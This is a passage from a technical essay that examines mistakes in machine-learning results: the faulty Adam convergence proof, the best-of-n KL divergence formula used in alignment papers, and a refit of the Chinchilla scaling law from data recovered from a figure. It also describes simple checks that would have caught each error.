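Reddi, Kale and Kumar proved a second theorem that covers more realistic settings than $\beta_2 = 0.1$. For any constants with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the recommended ones, there is a similar problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The problem has one large slope followed by many small ones, and the large slope depends on the constants. A third theorem proves the same result for slopes drawn at random. The decaying $\beta_1$ in the original theorem does not help, since the trouble comes from $\beta_2$. Reddi, Kale and Kumar also ran Adam with $\beta_1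 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$ on a repeating cycle of one slope of 1,010 and a hundred slopes of −10. Adam went to +1, although the best point is −1.

### The repairs

AMSGrad divides by the square root of the largest $v$ so far instead of the current one. The denominator therefore never shrinks, so $\Gamma_t$ can't be negative, and the proof step that failed for Adam is valid. In the three-slope problem, every move is divided by the same number, about 2.865, and the method goes to −1. Reddi, Kale and Kumar also proposed a version that keeps Adam's formula but raises $\beta_2$ over time. With $\beta_2 = 1 - 1/t$, $v$ becomes a plain average of all the squared slopes, as in AdaGrad.

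AMSGrad's own proof had the sign mistake, since repaired, that Tran and Le found. The multipliers it enlarged were $1/(1-\beta_{1,t})$, where $\beta_{1,t}$ is the decaying version of $\beta_1$. These multiply the difference

$$(w_t-w^*)^2 - (w_{t+1}-w^*)^2,$$

which is positive when a step brings the parameter closer to the best point and negative when it takes it further away. Tran and Le ran two steps of AMSGrad on the problem with slopes of 1,010 and −10. The parameter went from 1 to 0.99684 and back up to 0.99706, so the difference was positive and then negative. (From these positions, the first difference is 0.0126, ten times the value they print, but only the sign matters.) They found the same oversight in four other proofs, including Kingma and Ba's.

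In a 2017 master's thesis at Oxford, David Martínez Rubio found mistakes in the original proof, according to Akrout and Tweed (2021) in *On a Conjecture Regarding the Adam Optimizer*. Bock, Goppold and Weiß (2018) report in *An improvement of the convergence proof of the ADAM-Optimizer* that Bock and Goppold had also found mistakes in the proof while working independently on their own master's theses. The three repaired several parts of it but could not prove Lemma 10.4 in the appendix, so they restated the lemma as a conjecture that, if proved, would complete the argument.

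For one parameter, the conjecture is that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\hat m_t^2}{\sqrt{t\,\hat v_t}} \le \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\beta_1^2}{\sqrt{\beta_2}} < 1,$$

where the hats mark the averages with the correction for starting at zero. Akrout and Tweed refuted it in a few lines. They set $\beta_1=\beta_2$ and let both shrink towards zero. Then $\hat m_t$ becomes $g_t$, $\hat v_t$ becomes $g_t^2$, and for positive slopes the conjecture reduces to

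$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{g_t}{\sqrt t} \le 2\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}.$$

With slopes $g_t = 1/\sqrt t$, the left side is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1T$ and the right side is twice the square root of the same sum. Any number above 4 is larger than twice its square root, and this sum passes 4 at the 31st term, so the left side is larger from then on. Both sides change continuously with the constants, so the conjecture also fails for some positive values of the constants. In a run with $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.1$, the left side first exceeded the right at step 59.

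Akrout and Tweed also proved a replacement bound, which has an extra factor that grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$. For $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the bound requires $\beta_2$ to be at least 0.99. The recommended value of 0.999 meets this requirement, but the 0.95 used to train many language models does not.

The false lemma was a less serious error than the sign mistake, because the proof needs only some bound on that sum that grows slowly enough, and the analysis of AMSGrad has one. Even if Bock's conjecture had been true, it could not have completed the proof, because Bock and colleagues had kept the step that replaces the squared distance with $D^2$. They still concluded that Adam's average regret goes to zero. Their preprint came out in April 2018, the same year Reddi, Kale and Kumar's paper appeared at a conference.

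### How both kinds of theorem can be true

Adam has convergence theorems as well as counterexamples. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) proves that Adam approaches a point where the slope is zero on smooth problems with bounded slopes, convex or not, if the step size and decay constants are suitable. Zhang and colleagues prove in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2022) and *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) that Adam converges with its formula unchanged if one chooses $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ after the problem is fixed.

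This seems to contradict Reddi, Kale and Kumar, but the two results make their choices in opposite orders:

- For every problem of a certain kind, there exist $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with which Adam converges.
- For every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, there exists a problem on which Adam does not converge.

In the three-slope problem with $\beta_1=0$, every first slope above 2 has a $\beta_2$ high enough to send Adam to the correct end, but no single $\beta_2$ is high enough for all of them. When the first slope is 3, Adam goes to the wrong end if $\beta_2$ is 0.1 and to the correct end if it is above about 0.47. A $\beta_2$ of 0.9 therefore works for that slope, but changing the slope to 2.05 sends Adam the wrong way again, by 0.02 step sizes per cycle. A higher $\beta_2$ would fix that too, but Adam would fail again with a first slope still closer to 2.

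People who train models usually fix both constants in advance, often copying them from an earlier paper. The convergence theorems then apply only if those constants happen to suit the problem. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* states in its abstract that Adam does not converge with its default settings.

Reddi, Kale and Kumar's second theorem did not cover constants with $\beta_1 \ge \sqrt{\beta_2}$, and its large slope had to grow as either constant approached 1. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty removed both limits in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They return to the three-step cycle, with a first slope of $2+\delta$. When $\delta$ is zero, the three slopes cancel and plain gradient descent has no net drift, but they show that Adam still drifts towards +1 for every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. Adam's drift changes continuously with the slope, so it must still be towards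 +1 when $\delta$ is slightly above zero. The best point is then −1, and the average regret approaches $2\delta/3$.

They extend the result to several related optimizers, including Muon and AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters a little at each step. For Adam, the result also holds when the slopes come in random order, so a fixed cycle is not essential. Other work also suggests this. According to Heilman and Mohanty's summary, *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves that on a class of bowl-shaped problems with random data, Adam converges to the true minimum only if the data distribution is symmetric.

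Zhang and colleagues had already given an example of divergence for all $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, without the limits at −1 and 1. Heilman and Mohanty report gaps in it. The example joins a straight line and a parabola at −1, with an adjustable constant $a$. For most of its functions, the line equals $a$ at that point and the parabola equals $\tfrac32 - \tfrac{a}{2}$. These values agree only when $a=1$, so for any other $a$ the function has a jump there.

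The proof covers only $a = 1$, and one of its conditions seems to require $\beta_1 < \sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $\beta_1$ would have to be below 0.032, so the proof would not cover the usual settings. Heilman and Mohanty consider the first problems fixable and suggest a different example that should give the full result. They raise no objection to the convergence theorem, which is a separate result.

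### What the error cost

The false theorem seems to have done little harm in practice. Heilman and Mohanty count nearly 250,000 citations of Adam's paper, and they think Adam is still more widely used than AMSGrad. They list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models trained with Adam or AdamW. All four came out after the counterexample was public and used settings for which Reddi, Kale and Kumar had proved that Adam fails to converge to the optimum on some problems.

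One reason may be that at those settings the bad problems are either very mild or rather special. Heilman and Mohanty's formulas for the steady cycle imply that with GPT-3's $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, Adam goes the wrong way only if the first slope is between 2 and about 2.0027. The average regret is then below 0.002, on losses that range over several units. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the upper limit on the first slope falls to about 2.00005.

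Longer cycles are worse for Adam. In the problem with slopes of 1,010 and −10, the loss per step at +1 is about 0.2 higher than at the best point. Reddi, Kale and Kumar think that something similar can happen in real training, when a few batches produce rare but informative large slopes whose influence fades too soon. They argue that this is also a reason to keep $\beta_2$ high, which is useful advice that could not have been derived from the original theorem.

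The theorem also had little to do with why people used Adam. Akrout and Tweed point out that even AMSGrad's valid guarantee is weaker than the one for simple gradient descent, so it can't explain why such methods do better on neural networks. They conclude that Adam is inferior to gradient descent in the convex setting, and suggest that this setting lacks something important. In a neural network, the slopes change as the parameters move into new regions, so discarding old slopes could be an advantage. This conjecture would explain why the flaw that invalidates the theorem does so little harm in practice.

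Reddi, Kale and Kumar found in experiments that AMSGrad did better than Adam on a convex image-classification problem and on a small convolutional network. They called the study preliminary, and the tests were tiny by later standards. Most practitioners evidently did not consider the improvement, or the guarantee, enough reason to switch.

The effect on the literature is easier to document. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) restates the false claim as "Theorem 1 (Adam has no-regret)" and attributes the proof to Kingma and Ba. It adds that gradient descent and AdaGrad satisfy the same bound, so an argument that needs only some optimizer with vanishing average regret could use either instead. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) still give Adam a regret of order $\sqrt T$, seven years after the counterexample. Researchers also spent years on repairs, including at least one attempt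 to prove a false statement.

### Checks that would have caught it

Working through the proof by hand reveals two warning signs. Lemma 10.4 in Kingma and Ba has $1-\gamma$ in its denominator, but the last line of its proof has $(1-\gamma)^2$ and an extra factor $G_\infty$, the bound on the slopes. The main theorem uses the formula from the proof instead of the one stated in the lemma. The theorem also assumes a limit on the distance between points that Adam visits, but its proof uses a limit on the distance to $w^*$, which Adam may never visit. Restricting $w$ to a bounded range, as Reddi, Kale and Kumar do, fixes the second problem.

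Changing the scale is another quick test. Lemma 10.3 is the inequality

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{|g_t|}{\sqrt{t}} \le 2\,G_\infty \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t^2}.$$

If every slope becomes ten times smaller, the left side shrinks by a factor of ten and the right side by a factor of a hundred, because $G_\infty$ shrinks as well. The inequality must therefore fail for small enough slopes. A single step with a slope of 0.1 is a counterexample, since the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.02. The proof by induction also fails for small slopes, because its first case is false whenever the bound on the slopes is below one half. Its last line also drops a factor of 2. These mistakes can be repaired, but finding them would have been a good reason to read the rest slowly.

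The fatal step needs a check of signs. Wherever a proof replaces a factor with something larger, the reader should look at what it multiplies and ask whether that can be negative. If the answer isn't obvious, a few numbers will often settle it. Take the default $\beta_2 = 0.999$, include the correction for starting at zero, and let the first slope be 1 and the second 0. Then $\hat v_1 = 1$ and $\hat v_2 = 0.49975$, so

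$$\Gamma_2 = \frac{\sqrt{2\times0.49975}-1}{\alpha} \approx -\frac{0.00025}{\alpha}.$$

Two steps are enough to show that the assumption is false at the recommended setting. The value is small enough that someone glancing at a graph could mistake it for zero or rounding error, so a program should test its sign exactly.

A short script can do this for the whole proof. It runs the algorithm on many sequences of slopes, computes both sides of every inequality, and reports any line where the left side is larger. This would also have exposed the mistake in AMSGrad's proof, which Tran and Le showed with only two steps. But the script can miss mistakes if the sequences are too short or too random. Bock's conjecture holds for the first 58 steps of Akrout and Tweed's run, and random slopes might never have violated it. The sequences should therefore include long ones and patterned ones, such as slopes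 that shrink steadily, or one large slope followed by many small ones.

The theorem's conclusion is worth testing separately, without relying on the proof. Problems with one parameter, linear losses and a repeating cycle of two or three slopes form a family small enough to search completely. For each choice of slopes and constants, a program can compute the best fixed point and run the algorithm to see where it goes. The search has to include values that nobody would use in practice. At the default settings, Adam handles the slopes 3, −1, −1 correctly, and a search with only those settings and whole-number slopes of that size would have found nothing wrong. But the theorem also covers $\beta_2 = 0.1$, so a failure there is enough to disprove it.

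Kingma and Ba tested their theory by training a convex model on handwritten digits and film reviews, using the step size that the theorem requires, and found the results consistent with the theory. These experiments were very unlikely to expose the error, because the theorem is about the worst possible sequence of losses and the datasets were ordinary.

It also helps to test a theorem's conclusion before repairing its proof. Bock and colleagues found real mistakes and went straight to repairing them line by line. If they had first looked for a small problem on which Adam fails, they might have learned that no correct proof existed. A proof assistant would also have rejected the $D^2$ step, but that would not have shown that the theorem was false.

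## Checking a formula on a case that can be computed: best-of-n sampling

Testing a theorem like Adam's requires searching for a counterexample. A formula is easier to test because its result can be compared with the right answer in one small case. Several well-known alignment papers treated a formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as exact, but computing the divergence for a model with only two possible outputs shows that it isn't.

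### What the formula is for

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model's parameters alone, but outputs with high rewards come out more often than before, so the procedure amounts to a new policy. The formula for its KL divergence from the reference policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The formula gives 0 for one draw, 0.19 for two, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

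This number is the horizontal coordinate of best-of-n on graphs of reward against distance from the reference policy, like the one Ziegler and colleagues drew. Researchers use such graphs to see when further optimization starts to do harm. For a policy trained with reinforcement learning, they can estimate the distance from the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy assign to sampled outputs, although training code can get this estimate wrong too. Best-of-n has no second model to compute an output's probability of being kept, which depends on how its reward compares with those of all the other possible outputs. With the formula, researchers need only n to calculate the distance.

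### Where it comes from

The derivation starts by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each possible output. Each stretch is as long as its output's probability, and the stretches run in order of reward, from the worst output at 0 to the best at 1. Drawing from the reference policy is then the same as drawing a uniform random number and taking the output whose stretch it falls in. Best-of-n draws n numbers and takes the output for the largest.

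The largest number is below $v$ only if all n are, which has probability $v^n$, so its density is $nv^{n-1}$. The density of a single uniform draw is 1. The divergence between the two is

$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log(nv^{n-1})\,dv = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log v\,dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the second integral equals $-1/n$.

The algebra is right, but it gives the divergence for the random numbers, and the researcher wants the divergence for the outputs. Within any one stretch, the largest of n numbers is more likely to fall near the top end than near the bottom. The integral includes this unevenness in the divergence from the reference policy, although every point in the stretch stands for the same text. If every stretch is very narrow, the density hardly changes across it and the resulting overestimate is negligible. The overestimate matters when a stretch is so wide that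 several of the n numbers are likely to land in it, which means that the model is likely to produce the same output more than once. The formula therefore relies on an unstated assumption that repeats are unlikely.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues at Google, uses this to prove that the formula is an upper bound. The excess in each stretch is a probability multiplied by a KL divergence, and neither can be negative.

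### A model with two outputs

Beirami and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability $2^{-n}$. For two draws, the new probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\tfrac14\log\frac{1/4}{1/2} + \tfrac34\log\frac{3/4}{1/2} = -0.173 + 0.304 = 0.131.$$

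The formula gives 0.193. The derivation accounts for the whole difference of 0.062, with 0.048 coming from the stretch for output 0 and 0.014 from the stretch for output 1. The table also includes the estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose as a replacement.

| n | True divergence | Proposed estimator | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.499 | 0.636 |
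| 16 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

As in the earlier yes/no example, the true value can't exceed $\log 2 = 0.693$. The formula's value has no upper bound, and it is already above 0.693 at n = 5.

A companion formula for the win rate also fails on this model. The win rate is how often a best-of-n output has a higher reward than a fresh output from the reference policy, with ties counting half. If there are no ties, the highest of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be any of them, which gives a win rate of n/(n+1). With only two possible outputs, ties are common, so the win rate is 0.625 instead of 0.667 for n = 2, and it approaches 0.75 instead of 1 for large n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, too, is only an upper bound.

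### Short outputs, long outputs and ties

How wrong the formula is depends on the model and the prompt. Beirami and colleagues prove that it overstates the divergence by at most

$$2n(n-1)\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ under the reference policy. The sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical, and n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs. The error is therefore at most four times the expected number of matching pairs.

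Long outputs can be very unlikely to match. If two outputs that have agreed so far agree on the next token 60 percent of the time, two 40-token outputs match completely about once in 750 million pairs, and the formula's error is at most 0.011 even for n = 2,048. Two three-token outputs match 22 percent of the time, and the bound on the error at n = 2 is 0.86, which is too large to be useful because the formula itself gives 0.193. The agreement rate matters as much as the length. At 90 percent, which a low sampling temperature might produce, two 40-token outputs match about once in 68 pairs.

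The limit is also very conservative. With 100 equally likely outputs and n = 16, there is a 72 percent chance that some output appears twice, and the limit is 4.8, but the formula's error is only 0.001. With 10,000 outputs and n = 1,000, the expected number of matching pairs is about 50, and the error is about 0.0004. The errors are small because most of the repeated outputs don't win. Beirami and colleagues give a better rule of thumb in their conclusion, which is that the formula is accurate when n times the reference probability of the winning output is far below 1.

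If the product is far above 1, the error can be arbitrarily large. As n grows, best-of-n becomes almost certain to return the output with the highest reward. If the reference policy gives that output a probability of $\varepsilon$, the true divergence approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and never exceeds it, while the formula keeps growing with $\log n$. For example, suppose a model answers "Paris" 90 percent of the time when asked for the capital of France, and the reward function ranks this answer highest. The divergence can never exceed 0.105, but the formula gives 2.05 for n = 20.

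Beirami and colleagues included this question when they tested Google's language model Gemma 9B on four hand-picked prompts. On the two prompts with the most predictable answers, the formula was already loose at around 20 draws. They used the answer's own likelihood as the reward, which ranks the most probable answer highest and so makes the ceiling as low as possible. But they saw similar trends with a reward for short answers.

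The formula can still be wrong for long outputs if many of them have the same reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, half of the model's programs pass, and best-of-n breaks ties at random. Even if the model never writes the same program twice, best-of-n only moves probability from failing programs to passing ones. The divergence is therefore the same as in the two-output example and never exceeds 0.693.

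The proof by Beirami and colleagues assumes that no two outputs have the same reward, so it doesn't cover this case. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the upper bound to tied rewards and to infinitely many outputs. Its proof starts from the largest of n exponential random numbers, converts it into a reward and then converts the reward into an output. Neither conversion can increase a KL divergence, by the data processing inequality.

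Mroueh also showed that the formula is exact only when every output has a different reward and the rewards are spread continuously, which takes infinitely many outputs. A language model with a length limit has finitely many, so for text the formula is always at least slightly too high once n is above 1. Similarly, with a suitable reward, best-of-n matches the best KL-penalized policy exactly in a continuous example, but *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that with $d$ equally likely outputs the two differ by roughly $n/(8(n-2)d^2)$.

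Mroueh also gives upper bounds for several other measures of distance. The bound on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is 0.25 at n = 2. In the two-output example, the probability of output 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, a difference of exactly 0.25, so the bound can't be lowered.

### The proposed estimator

The replacement that Beirami and colleagues propose needs one more number, the probability $\varepsilon$ that the reference policy gave to the output that won:

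$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Bigl(\log n + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{n-1}{n}\Bigr) + \bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

Researchers would compute this for many runs of best-of-n and take the average. The result always lies between zero and the old formula.

If $\varepsilon$ were the probability of the highest-reward output, the expression would be a proven upper bound on the divergence. Nobody knows which output that is, so the estimator uses the probability of the output selected in each run. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is still an upper bound. They report that tens of thousands of randomly generated examples agree with this, but they have no proof. Random tests might not have exposed Bock's false conjecture about Adam, so it is better to treat the estimator as a good approximation than as a guaranteed upper bound.

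The estimate from a single run can also be very misleading. Suppose a model gives one output 99 percent of the time and a better one 1 percent of the time, and n is 100. The estimator gives 0.01 in the 37 percent of runs where the better output is never sampled, and 3.59 in the rest. The average over runs is 2.28, close to the true value of 2.27, while the formula gives 3.62.

The estimator doesn't solve the problem of ties. In the example with programs, each winner has a tiny probability, so the estimator gives almost the same number as the formula. In that case, you can calculate the divergence directly from the pass rate.

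### How the formula spread

The earliest known statement of the formula is in a footnote by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared best-of-n with policies trained by PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. At the same average reward, human labelers found the two methods' summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had moved further from the starting model. The footnote says one can calculate the divergence of best-of-n "analytically" and gives the formula without a derivation, a source or a condition.

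In April 2022, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao discussed the formula in an OpenAI blog post, *Measuring Goodhart's law*. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) They stated the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has a probability above zero, so it is a little unfair of Beirami and colleagues to call the assumption implicit. But every text that a language model can produce is a point mass, and Hilton and Gao went straight on to an example from WebGPT, a model that answers questions in text. The condition also doesn't rule out ties.

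Six months later, Hilton and Gao, with Schulman, published the best-known study to use the formula, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The paper uses the formula to compute the divergence of best-of-n and cites the appendix by Stiennon and colleagues, but leaves out the condition. A reader who follows that citation finds the bare footnote, not the blog post.

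Mroueh lists other papers that assumed the formula was exact, including the WebGPT paper and work on combining several reward models. But a paper can cite Gao and colleagues without depending on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), for example, borrows the curve they fitted to policies trained with reinforcement learning, and those policies' divergence doesn't come from the formula. Some later papers correctly give the formula as an upper bound, including *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), which credits Beirami and Mroueh.

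### Whether the earlier findings change

Schaeffer and colleagues call the formula a "loose upper bound" and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has re-examined the original studies to see what a correct calculation would change. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is nearly exact when every output is unlikely and no two outputs have the same reward. The formula is loose for some prompts and nearly exact for others, so how much the error matters depends on which prompts a study used and what it concluded from the formula.

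Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far one can optimize a flawed reward before the results get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people, and its judgments were the training data for smaller proxy models. As best-of-n selected harder for the proxy's reward, the gold reward rose and then fell. They described this with the curve

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

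where $R$ is the gold reward and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

This test doesn't depend on whether the formula is right. Putting the formula into the curve makes the predicted reward a function of n alone, so the prediction at n = 60,000 can be accurate even if the formula gives the wrong divergence there.

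They found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same gain. Since the formula can only overstate the distance for best-of-n, the true difference is at least as large, provided that they measured the distance for reinforcement learning correctly. The same goes for the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues. More generally, Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves based on the formula can only understate how well best-of-n does at a given distance.

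The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the distance at which the gold reward peaks, are less secure because they would change if the distances did. Gao and colleagues drew their prompts from a broad range of instructions, some of which could have short, predictable answers. If one prompt in ten had only one possible answer, the average divergence at n = 60,000 would be 9.0 instead of 10.0, even if the formula were exact for all the others, and $d$ would be 5 percent smaller.

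They also report that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL. For best-of-n, this only means that the peaks came at almost the same n, because the formula gives every policy the same KL at a given n. If the larger policy's answers were more predictable, its true KL could have been smaller.

An upper bound can show that best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, but not that it has moved far away. Hilton and Gao wrote that reaching 10 nats with best-of-n takes an n of about 60,000. But on a prompt where the best answer has a probability above 1 in 22,000, no value of n would reach 10 nats.

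Nobody seems to have published a re-analysis with the true divergences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated this kind of experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), and still used the formula as the "conventional" measure of optimization pressure. Their main finding is that the highest gold reward over all values of n grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. That result doesn't use the divergence, so correcting the formula wouldn't change it.

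A re-analysis would also be fairly easy. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, so anyone with those responses could compute their probabilities under the model. They excluded pairs of identical responses when they built the training data, which suggests that repeats were possible. My guess is that the correction is small for most long answers and large for a minority of prompts, but there isn't enough evidence to tell how large that minority is.

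### Testing a formula before using it

The check that would have caught this error takes a few minutes. It consists of choosing a case small enough to list every possibility, calculating the quantity from its definition, and comparing the result with the closed form. For best-of-n, a model with only one possible output is an even smaller case than a model with two. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change its output distribution, so the divergence is zero for every n.

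One comparison isn't enough, because the formula is always right at n = 1, and at n = 2 an error of 0.06 could be mistaken for rounding error in a rough simulation. It helps to try large values of n and to look for an upper bound on the true quantity, such as $\log 2$ for two equally likely outputs.

A tiny case can refute an equality, but it may not show how large the error is in real use. The next step is to enlarge the case until the formula works. For n = 16, the formula gives 1.835, while the true divergence is 0.693 with two equally likely outputs, 1.733 with ten and 1.834 with a hundred. The formula becomes accurate when there are many more outputs than draws, which suggests what condition is missing.

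A test that uses only equally likely outputs can miss other problems, so it should also include uneven probabilities and tied rewards. In one example from Beirami and colleagues, the best of five outputs has a probability of only 1 in 10,000. At n = 100, the true divergence is about 1.41, but the formula gives 3.62. The true divergence then barely changes until n is large enough for the samples to include the best output. At n = 100,000, it is 9.21, and the formula gives 10.51. No fixed correction to the formula would fit both points.

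A real model has too many possible outputs to list, but a researcher can count how often the winning text appears among the n samples and how many other texts in them share its reward. If repeats or ties are common, the formula gives the wrong number to plot.

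## Refitting published data: the Chinchilla scaling law

The constants in a fitted curve come from measurements, so a reader can't check the curve against a small case with a known answer, as is possible with the best-of-n formula. The reader has to get the measurements and repeat the fit. In 2024 four researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, did this for one of the Chinchilla scaling laws, using data they recovered from a figure in the paper.

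### The law and three ways to estimate it

The law predicts a language model's loss from its parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants printed in the paper, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

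The law also determines the compute-optimal size. At a fixed budget $C = 6ND$, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^\alpha = \beta B/D^\beta$. Solving for $N$ gives

$$N_{\mathrm{opt}} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If $a$ is 0.5, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $a$ in three ways. First, they trained models of many sizes for different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. Third, they fitted all five constants of the law to the final losses of the runs from the first two methods, which gave 0.46.

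### How the third method works

The fit compares logarithms, so that an error of 1 percent counts equally at every level of loss. The logarithm of the predicted loss is

$$\ln \hat L = \ln\left(e^{\ln E} + e^{\ln A - \alpha\ln N} + e^{\ln B - \beta \ln D}\right),$$

a form called log-sum-exp. The optimizer adjusts $\ln E$, $\ln A$ and $\ln B$ instead of the constants themselves. This keeps all three positive and avoids handling very large and very small numbers together.

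For each run, the residual $r$ is the predicted logarithm minus the measured one. The fitting loss turns residuals into a penalty with the Huber function,

$$\mathrm{Huber}_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta,\\ \delta\,(|r|-\delta/2) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $\delta = 0.001$. Small residuals count by their squares and large ones roughly in proportion to their size, so a few strange runs have less influence than they would under least squares. The threshold is about the size of the noise. When the team trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on five random subsets of the data, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.1 percent.

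The optimizer is L-BFGS, which moves downhill using the slope and an estimate of the curvature. It can get stuck in a local minimum, so they ran it from each point in a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting constants and kept the best result.

The Chinchilla paper computed an interval for $a$ with a bootstrap, which means refitting the law to random samples of the data and seeing how much the estimate varies. It used 100 samples, each with 80 percent of the runs, and reported the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates.

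### Warning signs in the published results

The table of results contains most of the evidence that something went wrong:

| Method | Estimate of $a$ | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss on the training curves | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 |
| Parabolas at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.462 to 0.534 |
| Fitted law | 0.46 | 0.454 to 0.455 |

The third interval doesn't overlap with either of the others, although the methods share much of their data. It is also 72 times narrower than the second. If the 80 percent samples were drawn without replacement, the interval would be about half as wide as it should be, which is far too small an effect to explain the difference. The estimate of 0.46 also lies outside its own interval. Rounding doesn't explain this, because the more precise constants give 0.4565, which is still outside it.

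The small difference between 0.46 and 0.50 has a large effect on how many training tokens the paper recommends. For a model with 67 billion parameters, a table in the appendix lists 1.5 trillion tokens by the first method, 1.7 trillion by the second and 4.1 trillion by the third. The third method's figure works out to 61 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on 20.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the third method favored smaller models. They explained that the optimal model size seemed to grow more slowly at high budgets, and that the fit followed the high-budget runs because the Huber loss treated many low-budget runs as outliers. This was plausible, and may have made the discrepancy look like a property of the data. The conference version, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, so reviewers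 and a prize committee evidently accepted the results too.

### Recovering the data from a figure

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, took their data from a scatter plot in which each dot is a training run. A dot's position shows the run's compute and model size, and its color shows the loss. The PDF stored the plot as vector graphics, a list of shapes with exact coordinates. The researchers converted the page to SVG, a text format for such graphics, and read off the position and fill color of every dot.

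They used the axis labels to convert each dot's position to compute and model size, then calculated the number of training tokens from $D = C/(6N)$. They read the loss by matching each dot's color to the color bar, which covers 2.00 to 5.00 on a logarithmic scale in 256 colors, so adjacent colors differ by about 0.36 percent in loss. Rounding to the nearest color adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percent, similar to the noise between training runs.

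This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. Five had unusually high losses, up to 70 percent above runs with similar compute. These five were also trained on the fewest tokens for their size, fewer than 0.4 per parameter. The main analysis excludes them and uses the other 240.

### The refit and the tests

Besiroglu and colleagues used the same fitting loss and grid of starting points. They drew 4,000 bootstrap samples of 240 runs to estimate the standard errors.

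| Constant | Published | Refit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 125 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

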